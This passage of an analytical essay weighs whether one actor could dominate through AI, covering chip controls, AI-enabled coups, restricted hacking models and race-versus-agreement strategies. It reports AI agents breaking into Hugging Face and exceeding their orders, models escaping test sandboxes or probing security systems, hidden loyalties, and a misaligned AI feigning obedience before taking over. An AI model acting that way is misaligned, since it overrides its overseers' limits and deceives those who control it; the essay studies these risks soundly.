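This is a good reply to the objection about spies, but technology also spreads in other ways. Customers would see what the products could do, and rivals could take the machines apart. One theft of files could also give a rival the whole model. The AIs doing the research may not keep secrets reliably, either. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face took actions nobody had ordered.

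Even without secrecy, a follower may copy too slowly. Suppose it needs six months to take apart a new robot and build its own version. If the leader's research runs at ten times its former speed, the leader makes five years of progress at the old pace in those six months, and the copy is obsolete when it appears. But if the follower's own AI also sped up the copying tenfold, it would need only about 18 days. A follower a few months behind would probably have AI good enough to speed up much of this work, unless the leader was progressing so fast that its AI became far more capable in those few months.

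### Blocking a rival

Restricting chip sales is the mildest way to hold a rival back, since the leader and its allies only have to refuse to sell. Such restrictions are already having an effect. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory that feeds data to the processor, and China makes very little of it. Chinese companies stockpiled more than ten million stacks of foreign memory before American controls took effect in December 2024, but Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

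Smuggling offsets part of China's chip shortage. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 China had received smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle estimate is about a third of China's total computing power at the time. In Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Juniewicz compares trade records from 2024 and 2025. China reported importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but it doesn't prove that all the servers missing from Malaysia's records contained them.

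Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. According to Anthropic, Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models in South-East Asian data centres, using American chips that are banned from export to China. This is legal because the export controls cover sales but not remote access. Anthropic also accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers and train their own models on them, which is called distillation. A company can look for such accounts, but it can't sell access to its model without showing customers the answers.

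None of this is likely to give China as many chips as the United States. Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions of chips needed to close most of the gap. It calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as it could get from Chinese suppliers in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. But a follower that copies the leader's results may need fewer chips to stay within a few months of it.

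A rival will also respond to restrictions. Chip shortages give Chinese developers a reason to adapt their models to Huawei's chips, and the problems they find help Huawei improve its chips and software. Epoch AI says this cycle has barely begun and expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Restrictions therefore can't stop a rival's progress, but they can keep it behind for years, which may be long enough if AI advances quickly.

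To stop a rival, the leader would have to use sabotage or threats. Its hackers might corrupt training runs or damage data centres, and the rival might not know at first why its models were failing. But if each attack set the rival back three months, the leader would need four successful attacks a year to halt the rival's progress, and each one would give the rival a chance to learn how it was done. The rival could also spread its work over more sites, disconnect them from the internet and attack the leader's data centres in return. Sabotage did not end Iran's nuclear programme, and China has far more money, engineers and weapons than Iran.

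A threat of force would work only if the rival believed the leader could carry it out without unacceptable losses, and a nuclear power can threaten to retaliate. The leader would generally need a decisive advantage already to force such a rival to give up advanced AI. So the fourth premise of the argument for dominance, that the leader can keep others from catching up, depends on the second, that the leader's weapons can defeat nuclear powers. The exception is a rival that doesn't respond, perhaps because it hasn't noticed how far ahead the leader is or doesn't think AI is worth a war.

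A leader with the necessary power might also decline to use it, as the United States did during its nuclear monopoly, but its rivals could not count on that. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* points out that a country that learns its enemy will soon have an unbeatable weapon can either surrender or take a desperate risk to destroy the project first. A leader that openly planned to stop its rivals would give them a reason to attack while they still could.

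## Who the one actor could be

Robot forces would obey whoever controlled their software, though strategists usually describe the leader in AI as a country. The controller could be a government, an alliance, the company that built the AI, a few people inside any of these, or an AI system acting for itself. The fifth premise of the argument for dominance, that the leader acts as one and chooses to dominate, means something different in each case.

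### What each would still need

| Actor | Territory and factories | Legal authority | Whose obedience it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state or alliance | Has both | At home, but not over other countries | Soldiers, officials and AI companies, or machines that replace them |
| An AI company | Has data centres, but little heavy industry and no territory | Only what a state allows | Employees, suppliers and the state it operates in |
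| A few people inside a state or company | Must take over an institution that has them | Only what their offices give them | Everyone in a position to stop them |
| An AI system | Must use other people's | None | People or robots that can act for it |

A state comes closest to having what a singleton would need. An alliance has more territory and industry than any one member, but would find it harder to act as one. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share chips and AI defences while each member kept full authority over its own affairs. Such a coalition might be stronger than any rival, but it would not be a singleton, because no single body could decide for all its members.

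An AI company has the models and the people who understand them best. Amodei, who runs one, named AI companies as a risk in their own right in a January 2026 essay, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. He thinks the main things they lack are the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and that much of what they would have to build to rule would be illegal. In the June essay, he compares the danger to the East India Company, which had an army of around 200,000 men by 1803 and went on to rule much of India. But that company held its powers under a British charter and never controlled Britain itself, and the British government took over its rule in 1858.

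A small group that seized the leading state would gain its factories, nuclear weapons and AI, so it would not have to outproduce the world or build an army from nothing. Christiano's objection that a small team can't outcompete everyone else is therefore weak against a team that takes over a great power. The group would still face other countries' nuclear weapons, though, and it might lose allies, skilled workers and some of its lead because of the coup.

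### Soldiers who can refuse

Every past ruler has depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse an order, delay it or tell someone about it. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit would not storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal stops a ruler only if enough people refuse, or if the ruler fears that they will. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the leadership replaced him and the army went in.

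In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson draws on *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh to explain why expectations matter so much in a coup. Most soldiers don't want to fight their own comrades, so in a crisis they join whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. If nobody objects, each soldier takes the others' silence for support. A tenth of an army can take power this way even if most of the rest would prefer the old government.

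In an established democracy, the same expectations protect the government. Soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution, so an officer who proposed a coup would expect his colleagues to arrest him. More than 200 coups succeeded worldwide between 1950 and 2010, but even attempts were rare in mature democracies. Davidson thinks these democracies are less secure against elected leaders who gradually remove the checks on their own power, as happened in Venezuela.

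A ruler would not have to persuade fully autonomous machines to obey. Davidson thinks that if 10 percent of a robot army secretly obeyed a plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that could be enough for the plotter to succeed. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. In March 2026 he gave the example of a single leader with 10 million drones, according to Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026). If each operator could supervise 1,000 drones, that army would still need 10,000 people who might refuse, whereas a fully autonomous one would need almost no operators.

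Amodei's company, Anthropic, also works for the armed forces he is warning about. The Decoder reports that it has a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI for the US Department of Defense.

Robots could also be a stronger check on unlawful orders than soldiers are. When a general gives such an order, some soldiers refuse and others obey. Robots that run copies of the same model would tend to make the same choice, so if the model were trained to refuse, the whole force could refuse. But a single mistake in that training could make the whole force obey, and very few people would decide how to train the model.

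### How AI could make a coup easier

The fullest account of this danger is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a threat analysis by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They reason from past coups and from what future AI might do, and illustrate their argument with invented scenarios. They consider AI that outperforms top human experts in weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. They say this is far beyond the AI that existed when they wrote. The paper identifies three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to a leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful capabilities.

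**AI workforces loyal to a leader.** In one scenario, a government rushes to replace its soldiers with robots because of tension with a rival power. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both him and the law, but don't specify which takes priority. When he later gives an illegal order that helps him take power, the robots may carry it out. He can do all this openly and without superhuman strategic advice. Davidson thinks current American law might even permit robots that simply obey the president, because the people who wrote it never imagined a robot army. But he believes such robots would violate the Constitution's intent.

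A leader could also replace civil servants with AI systems that never refused orders or leaked information. These systems could help him monitor opponents and enforce laws selectively, and he could gradually remove the remaining checks on his power without using the army.

**Hidden loyalties.** An AI system might appear to serve an institution while secretly serving one person. Davidson and his co-authors think the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. If the executive's AI helped build later systems, the hidden loyalty could spread to them and eventually reach the armed forces. Military testers might miss it if the company's AI was much better than theirs.

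Researchers have already built models that conceal a goal until they can act on it. This shows that hidden goals are possible, but not that anyone could hide one from a military's checks. A 2025 paper described such deception as still basic and easy to discover, and secretly adding a loyalty to a prominent model as very difficult. Better AI could make a secret loyalty harder to find, but it could also improve the methods for detecting it.

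**Exclusive access.** A few people might have far more capable AI than everyone else. Rising costs could reduce the number of leading developers, or a government could merge them into one project. Within a developer, executives could keep the best model for themselves once AI had replaced the researchers who would otherwise need it. They could then try to take control of the army's robots by hacking, secretly build their own weapons, or outmanoeuvre their political opponents.

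Hacking an army's robots would work only after the army had bought a great many of them, and a secret arms programme would need largely automated factories. A political campaign needs neither, so it could become possible much sooner. But Davidson expects AI to master political strategy later than coding or mathematics, because developers have no quick way to check whether a political plan works. He also doubts that exclusive access to AI with this skill would be enough by itself, and thinks its most obvious use would be to help a leader get loyal AI into the army and government.

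### Proposed safeguards

Forethought's main proposal for safeguarding armed forces is to divide control. Different officers could command separate groups of machines, or several people could have to approve any order to a large group. Armed forces could also buy AI from several independent developers, so that hidden loyalties in one developer's AI would not affect every weapon. Amodei suggests that a court or legal review panel could hold an off-switch, and that governments should ban the use of fully autonomous weapons at home.

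The authors propose that AI companies' models refuse to help anyone break the law, get around security or insert a hidden loyalty. Independent auditors would examine the models and their training data, and security rules would apply even to the chief executive. Companies would tell employees, legislators from all major parties and outside experts what their best models can do, including models used only internally. Several institutions, rather than one, would oversee any capability too dangerous to release.

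A leader determined to seize power would try to remove these safeguards. The authors reply that he would need other people's consent to remove some of them, and that many leaders would attempt a coup only if they had an easy opportunity. They also hope contracts will help, since a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms alone. But the Pentagon insisted on using Claude without Anthropic's guardrails, which shows how hard a government may push against such terms.

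Divided control is also a military disadvantage, because every extra approval takes time that a government at war might decide it doesn't have. Similarly, a single national AI project might protect secrets better and so preserve a lead over foreign rivals, but fewer independent people would be able to notice or stop a plot inside it.

### The restricted models of 2026

AI companies have begun to keep powerful hacking models from the general public. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted to give the software industry time to fix its flaws and expected similar capabilities to spread soon, according to Willison (2026). The programme began with nearly 50 partners, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that the company later invited about 150 more organisations.

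OpenAI took a similar approach in September with GPT-6 Astra. It limited the model's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers that included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI declined to name those organisations.

By November, Anthropic was offering one model in two versions. Fable 5.2 is widely available but blocks tasks such as writing working attacks, while Mythos 5.2 is for vetted users, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

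Restricted access gives defenders a head start. Some Glasswing participants reported at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The participants counted the flaws themselves, and Anthropic has not said how serious they were or how many have been fixed.

But restriction also lets a few people decide who can defend themselves with the best tools. Glasswing had no Indian members at first. The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Nasscom, India's software industry body, objected that Indian companies maintain code used around the world. In June, Anthropic extended access to organisations in more than 15 countries, including India.

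The US government can override Anthropic's choices. On 12 June a US export-control order forced the company to disable Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5, for all users. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, without explaining in detail how it had selected them (Nordqvist, *US clears limited return of Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026). The White House then cleared both models after a cyber review (Ticong, *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review*, 2026).

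This is a mild case of exclusive access. Roughly 200 organisations are far too many for a conspiracy, and a hacking model can't take over a country by itself. Outside testers, including AISI and METR, also examined the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release, so the company was not the only one that knew what the model could do. Davidson and his co-authors recommend giving strong hacking tools first to people who protect critical systems, provided several parties monitor their use.

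According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days by default so that it can look for misuse. But this doesn't help outsiders watch the company's own executives. A coup would be much more likely to start with people who already had the unrestricted model than with a vetted customer.

### Why a seizure of power might fail

Companies depend on states for police protection, enforceable contracts and permission to build data centres. The order of 12 June shows how quickly a government can shut down a company's most valuable product. Arms manufacturers have had powerful weapons for generations, yet Davidson knows of none that used them to stage a coup. He attributes this to the weapons needing soldiers, who are loyal to the state, and to governments buying from several manufacturers. Neither reason would apply if one company's AI designed and controlled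 most of a country's weapons. He still calls a corporate coup more speculative than a coup by a head of state, because there are few comparable cases in history, and most of those involved rich American companies in much poorer countries.

A government would also have years to notice that it was becoming dependent on one supplier. It could keep human soldiers, buy from competitors or take over the company. The danger is greatest if AI advances so fast that the government becomes dependent before it understands what the company can do, or if the people who should stop the company are part of the plot.

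People inside a company or government also disagree with one another. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Employees can therefore overrule the people who formally control an AI company, although in this case they sided with the chief executive against the board meant to oversee him. An executive whose AI could do all the research would no longer need employees' support, but until he replaced them, they could object, resign or warn the government.

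The spread of AI would weaken exclusive access too. Openly available models are only about half a year behind the best ones in hacking, so plotters with a secret model would lose much of their advantage long before any army had enough robots for them to hack. Forethought's scenarios therefore depend on either a much longer lead or progress so fast that a lead of a few months makes an enormous difference.

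But if powerful AI spreads, a coup may need fewer people. Booz Allen, a contractor to the US government, said that one analyst with Claude Mythos Preview reviewed eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months, according to unwire.hk. This was defensive work, and the company was describing its own success, but plotters could save labour too. A smaller plot is also less likely to be reported. If each member has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody does is about 8 percent with 50 members and 77 percent with five.

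Those five people would not have the only powerful AI, so the government could use its own to expose false announcements and restore its communications. The spread of AI might therefore lead to more coup attempts but make each one less likely to succeed. A successful plotter would also have no special advantage over foreign countries, unless the coup took place in the country that already led in AI.

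### An AI system acting for itself

All these human plots assume that the AI obeys. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might pretend to obey until it no longer needed human help. Davidson and his co-authors warn that such a system could help a group seize power and later push the group aside. A president who did not know that his AI was misaligned might give it an army.

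Better alignment would make an AI takeover less likely, but it would not prevent a human coup, because a would-be dictator also wants machines that reliably do what he tells them. To protect against both, developers would have to build AI that people can control but that refuses to help anyone seize power.

There is evidence that models sometimes exceed their instructions, though not in ways that come close to a bid for power. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. But most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping, so the models may just have been trying to finish them. Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than earlier models that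 it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

OpenAI ran a similar test after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into surrounding security systems in 56 percent of trials, while Astra never did. The companies ran these tests on their own products, and a model that behaves well in a simulation may not obey in a war.

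An AI system that tried to rule would still need electricity, chips and someone to repair its data centres. It could hire or deceive people, but they might discover what it was doing and stop helping. It would need far less human help if people had already automated the army, the factories and the power stations. A dictator who replaced his soldiers with machines because soldiers can refuse orders would also lose their protection against those machines.

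## Policies that assume a leader could win

People who believe that one actor could gain a decisive advantage from AI often want opposite policies. Some want the United States to win the race and hold its lead. Others want the great powers to threaten to sabotage any project that aims at dominance, or to agree that nobody will build superintelligence. Each policy also depends on other assumptions. Racing makes sense only if agreements won't hold and rivals won't attack before the leader wins. Threatening sabotage deters a bid for dominance only if states can spot a dangerous project in time and stop it without starting a war. An agreement requires states to prefer shared restraint to winning and be able to detect cheating.

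### Win the race and hold the lead

In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that China could catch up with the United States in AI by stealing American algorithms and building bigger data centres. In the decade before he wrote, China added roughly as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. He therefore wants American AI companies to guard their secrets far more closely, build their largest data centres at home and work with the military.

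He also argues that a long lead would make AI safer. A country only two months ahead would have to rush through the most dangerous stage of AI development. With a two-year lead, it could stop for six months to check that it could trust its AI, and still be ahead. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on new weapons.

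The problem with this deal is that the United States would make its promise just as its rivals were losing any means of enforcing it. A rival that foresaw this would do better to act earlier, and Aschenbrenner himself expects strong incentives to disable enemy computing clusters before the leader pulls away. He cites the nuclear non-proliferation regime as a precedent, but the United States negotiated the 1968 treaty with the Soviet Union, which kept its own arsenal, whereas his deal would ask China to accept permanent inferiority.

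Anthropic's May 2026 paper makes a more cautious case for leading. To get the 12-to-24-month lead it wants, Anthropic asks the government to spend more on catching chip smugglers, stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips abroad, and restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines. It also wants a law clarifying that copying American models through distillation is illegal, and official support for exporting American AI. It cites an estimate that tighter restrictions would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI industry. In its favourable scenario, China would not match an American breakthrough of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use that time to set rules for the technology.

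Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without enough testing and discourage governments from regulating them. It says that, as of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results. It also cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures support the claim that American developers took more care, but they don't show that a longer lead over China would make them more careful, since a company two years ahead of China would still have American competitors a few weeks behind.

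Anthropic describes the competition as an ongoing contest with no finish line, in which adoption, exports and political stability matter as well as the quality of the models. If that is right, the United States would never reach the point where Aschenbrenner's deal becomes possible. It would have to keep holding China back year after year, and regain any months of its lead that it used for safety work.

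But Anthropic's policy does not fully depend on the theory of dominance. A one-year lead could help a country repair its software and bargain from strength even if the country could never defeat a nuclear power. Chinese officials may not find the distinction between a useful lead and dominance reassuring. In the same paper, Anthropic says an "overwhelming" American advantage would deter aggression. In his June 2026 essay, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

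### The race argument, premise by premise

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose a race, reconstruct the argument for one from four assumptions:

1. It will soon be possible to build artificial general intelligence, or some other AI of comparable power.
2. Whoever controls such AI while rivals do not gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. A country's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
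4. Some rival is already racing, or is likely to.

If all four are true, a country seems to have good reason to speed up its own AI development and slow everyone else's. The argument has had some influence in Washington. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build such AI first. The government's July 2025 AI plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

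Supporters of racing add that it would bring the benefits of good AI, such as cures and economic growth, sooner. They also say that safety researchers need powerful models to study, so slowing down AI would slow down safety research. The second point matters more, because without it, racing would only reduce the time available for safety research. But although it is a reason to have powerful models, it doesn't justify training the next ones before researchers have finished studying those they have.

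Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the fourth assumption is weak. They wrote in 2025 that governments were investing little in the most advanced AI, researchers still moved freely between countries, and anyone could download many of the leading models. They also cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no good evidence in China's public statements or spending that it was racing towards such AI. If the United States races because it expects China to, China may start racing in response.

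Some of this evidence is out of date. Anthropic says Chinese developers now keep their best models to themselves and Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. That still doesn't amount to a crash programme to build superintelligence, since a government may spend that much for ordinary economic reasons. But the assumption requires only that a rival is *likely* to race, and nobody can rule that out for a country that could change its policy in secret.

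The argument also leaves out the risk that the winner's own AI escapes its control. The winner would then gain nothing, so a government should compare the danger of losing with the danger of winning too fast. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example. Suppose the United States thinks its superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of escaping control and threatening human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds a superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead, but it would hold back if an agreement could cut the Chinese risk to 5 percent.

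For comparison, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. The 10 percent in the example is about 33,000 times as high.

### Threaten to sabotage any bid for dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) accept that superintelligence could give one state complete control over the others, and conclude that the others would never let that state finish building it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. When the paper was published, Alexandr Wang ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers. He has since moved to Meta to lead its effort to build superintelligence.

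They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. In theory, if a state started a project that could give it a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals would find out through spying and realise that they were in danger whether the project succeeded or failed. The state could use an obedient AI to dominate them, and an uncontrolled one could destroy everybody. The rivals would therefore disable the project before it was complete. Because every government can foresee this, none would start such a project.

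The attacks could begin quietly, with hackers or bribed employees corrupting the training data or altering the model. Training often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, so the developer might not suspect sabotage. If that failed, the rivals could launch open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power station. After that, they could fire missiles at the data centre or threaten the state's other assets, though Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

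Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that a state could protect its data centres from attack. No one can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage it during construction. For these reasons, Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the relationship between the leading AI powers, whether or not those powers recognise it.

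They mention an episode that makes this doubtful. In the early 1960s the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme. It was far stronger than China, could foresee the danger and had years to act, but it let China test its first bomb in October 1964. A government may find a rival's project intolerable in theory and still be unwilling to attack it.

MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in that a state threatens to attack a country that has not yet attacked anyone, rather than to strike back after an attack. If that country has nuclear weapons, it can make threats of its own to protect its data centres. The attacker would then have to believe it cared more about stopping the project than the other side did about finishing it.

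#### Spotting the project

Rivals have to know what a data centre is doing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a government that fires missiles at a site because it wrongly believes its opponent is training the most advanced AI yet there. The government might have been misled by the opponent's decision to start hiding its work. If intelligence agencies made 20 such judgements a year about harmless sites, each with a 1 percent chance of being a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 18 percent in a year and 63 percent in five years.

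Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that security would have to keep terrorists from stealing the models but still let foreign governments see the project and sabotage it. They think this is possible while the most advanced AI needs many thousands of chips, but it may not last. Better algorithms could spread training over smaller sites, and satellites can't observe the algorithms themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect sabotage to slow AI down for a while rather than stop it.

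Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate much of this. They want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections that would show which data centres only serve ordinary customers. To protect secrets, they suggest that an AI inspector could examine a site's code and report only whether it breaks the rules, though they admit this is speculative. They don't expect the standoff to last for decades either, and see it as a way to gain time for such arrangements.

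#### Drawing the line

Governments also need to know which step would provoke an attack. A nuclear test is a single event that instruments can detect, but AI improves a little with each model, and a state could keep advancing in steps too small to justify a war. Even the start of automated AI research is hard to use as a line, because companies have been handing research to their models gradually and no particular day marks the change.

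Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to explain their escalation ladders so that rivals don't mistake a cyberattack for the start of something worse. That would clarify how states would respond to a dangerous project, but not which projects count as dangerous. They say a state should expect sabotage if *any* rival considers its project an unacceptable risk. Leaving that threshold vague might make states more careful, since they wouldn't know how far they could go, but it would also make the threshold easier to cross by accident.

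#### Keeping sabotage from becoming war

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear that the quieter methods will stop working. An AI company could use its own models to find and repair the flaws that foreign hackers exploit, and it would guard its buildings and staff more closely as the stakes rose. Its rivals might then be left with only missile strikes. Even now, a government couldn't be sure of stopping an AI project with cyberattacks, given their poor record in past wars.

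To reduce this danger, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states develop more ways to hack AI projects and build data centres far from cities, so that a missile strike would kill fewer people. They also suggest that governments agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that each would remain vulnerable. But a government would find it hard to leave data centres exposed when hospitals, banks and its own armed forces depended on them. It also couldn't easily tell its companies to fix every security flaw that criminals might use while leaving some open to Chinese intelligence.

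The scheme requires each government to believe that advanced AI is either extremely dangerous or decisive, and to know that the others believe this too. A leader who regarded AI as an ordinary industry would not expect sabotage and would probably see it as unprovoked aggression.

### Agree not to build it

Katzke and Futerman try to show that the assumptions of those who want to race make racing a bad idea. They argue that if superintelligence would let its first owner defeat a nuclear power, and governments know this, a race would lead to three dangers, each of which the winner would have to survive.

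Before the United States could win a race to superintelligence, it might have to survive a war, because China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack it. Katzke and Futerman think the United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States wouldn't need to either. The United States might keep its project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so many chips and so much electricity. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to spend time on safety. China could also keep up by spying on the American project, and would have more reason to attack if the spying failed.

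Katzke and Futerman note that some American rhetoric gives China grounds for alarm. In 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies could use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and perhaps an "eternal 1991". Katzke and Futerman also cite a war game about a race to build AI this powerful, in which the players who were behind regularly used military force. The game is weak evidence, because its players didn't risk dying in a real war.

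The argument about war is clever but treats governments as either fully aware or unaware. A real government might be worried enough about superintelligence to spend heavily on AI, but still too doubtful to attack a nuclear power over it. It could also keep hoping to catch up until it was too late. A race could continue for years without a war, although any clear sign that the leader was about to succeed would make war more likely.

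The winner would then have to keep control of its AI. Katzke and Futerman point out that AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved very fast, since rivals could otherwise keep up. The faster it improved, the less time its developers would have to learn how to control it, and methods that worked on earlier models might fail. An AI that could defeat every army would also do the most harm if it escaped. This is the most convincing part of the paper. Aschenbrenner's two-year lead answers it only if rivals don't interfere with the United States during those two years.

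Finally, the country would have to remain a democracy, but the few people in charge of such an AI could use it to seize power at home. A secret, hurried project would have less time to design safeguards against this. Many Americans want to win the race to protect democracy, so this danger undermines their reason for racing.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma

Someone could accept all of this and still think a race is unavoidable. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think people who favour racing see the situation this way. Katzke and Futerman think it is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and will race only if it expects the other to race. The table uses their illustrative payoffs, with A's score first.

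| What the two states do | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 10, 10 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| A holds back, B races | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A scores 4 instead of 3 by racing if B holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. Each side gains by breaking a promise to hold back, so such a promise is worth little. In the trust dilemma, A still prefers to race if B races (1 instead of 0). But if B holds back, racing lowers A's score by eight points because it needlessly brings the risks of war and loss of control.

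Each side then has to decide how far it trusts the other. Let *p* be the chance that B holds back. A expects to score 10*p* by holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) by racing. Holding back is better when

10*p* > 1 + *p*,

which means that *p* must be above one in nine, or about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that checks on an agreement could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

This conclusion depends on the numbers Katzke and Futerman chose. They give a state 1 if both race and 0 if it alone holds back, which treats losing to a superintelligent rival as only slightly worse than racing against it. Anyone who fears a decisive advantage would put the loser's score much lower. If it were −50 and the other payoffs stayed the same, A would have to be more than 86 percent sure that B would hold back before doing so itself. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race might be nearly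 as disastrous as losing. If both states racing scored −40, the figure would fall to 56 percent. So the two sides disagree mainly about how much worse it is for a state to hold back alone than for both to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum try to move from one game to the other in smaller steps. Starting from the prisoner's dilemma in the table, they lower the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because of the risks, and the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. With these scores, racing is no longer always better, but it is never worse, so a cautious government would still race. Their case also requires that either a state makes its rival more likely to race by racing itself, or racing alone is dangerous enough to score below 3. They mention that human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory, which would support the lower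 score.

### Breakout and verification

Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement to ban superintelligence would fail because a country that broke it could gain an overwhelming advantage within months. In Situational Awareness he contrasts such a ban with the arms control of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each. If one had secretly built a few hundred more, the other could still have destroyed it. He thinks a ban would be like both countries giving up all their weapons, in which case a few secret bombs might be decisive. He also cites the naval treaties after the First World War as limits that failed while technology was changing fast.

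A ban can survive this objection only if the other parties notice a breakout and respond before it succeeds. Suppose a secret project needs 12 weeks, and inspectors visit every eight weeks and always recognise it. On average they will find it after four weeks, which leaves eight weeks to respond. In the worst case they will find it after eight weeks, which leaves four. If faster AI research cut the project to six weeks, one that started just after a visit could finish before the next. An agreement is therefore much easier to police if a decisive lead takes years to build than if it takes months.

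Inspections can also reveal too much. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because states can seldom prove that they are obeying a treaty without exposing military secrets. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that control works best when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into the wider economy and the armed forces. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would meet both, because satellites could see the enormous data centres it would need, and no economy would depend on an AI that didn't exist yet.

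Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a new model. A government could openly build data centres for ordinary services and then switch them to a secret project. Inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that control would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed far fewer chips. AI companies are now automating research that could produce those improvements.

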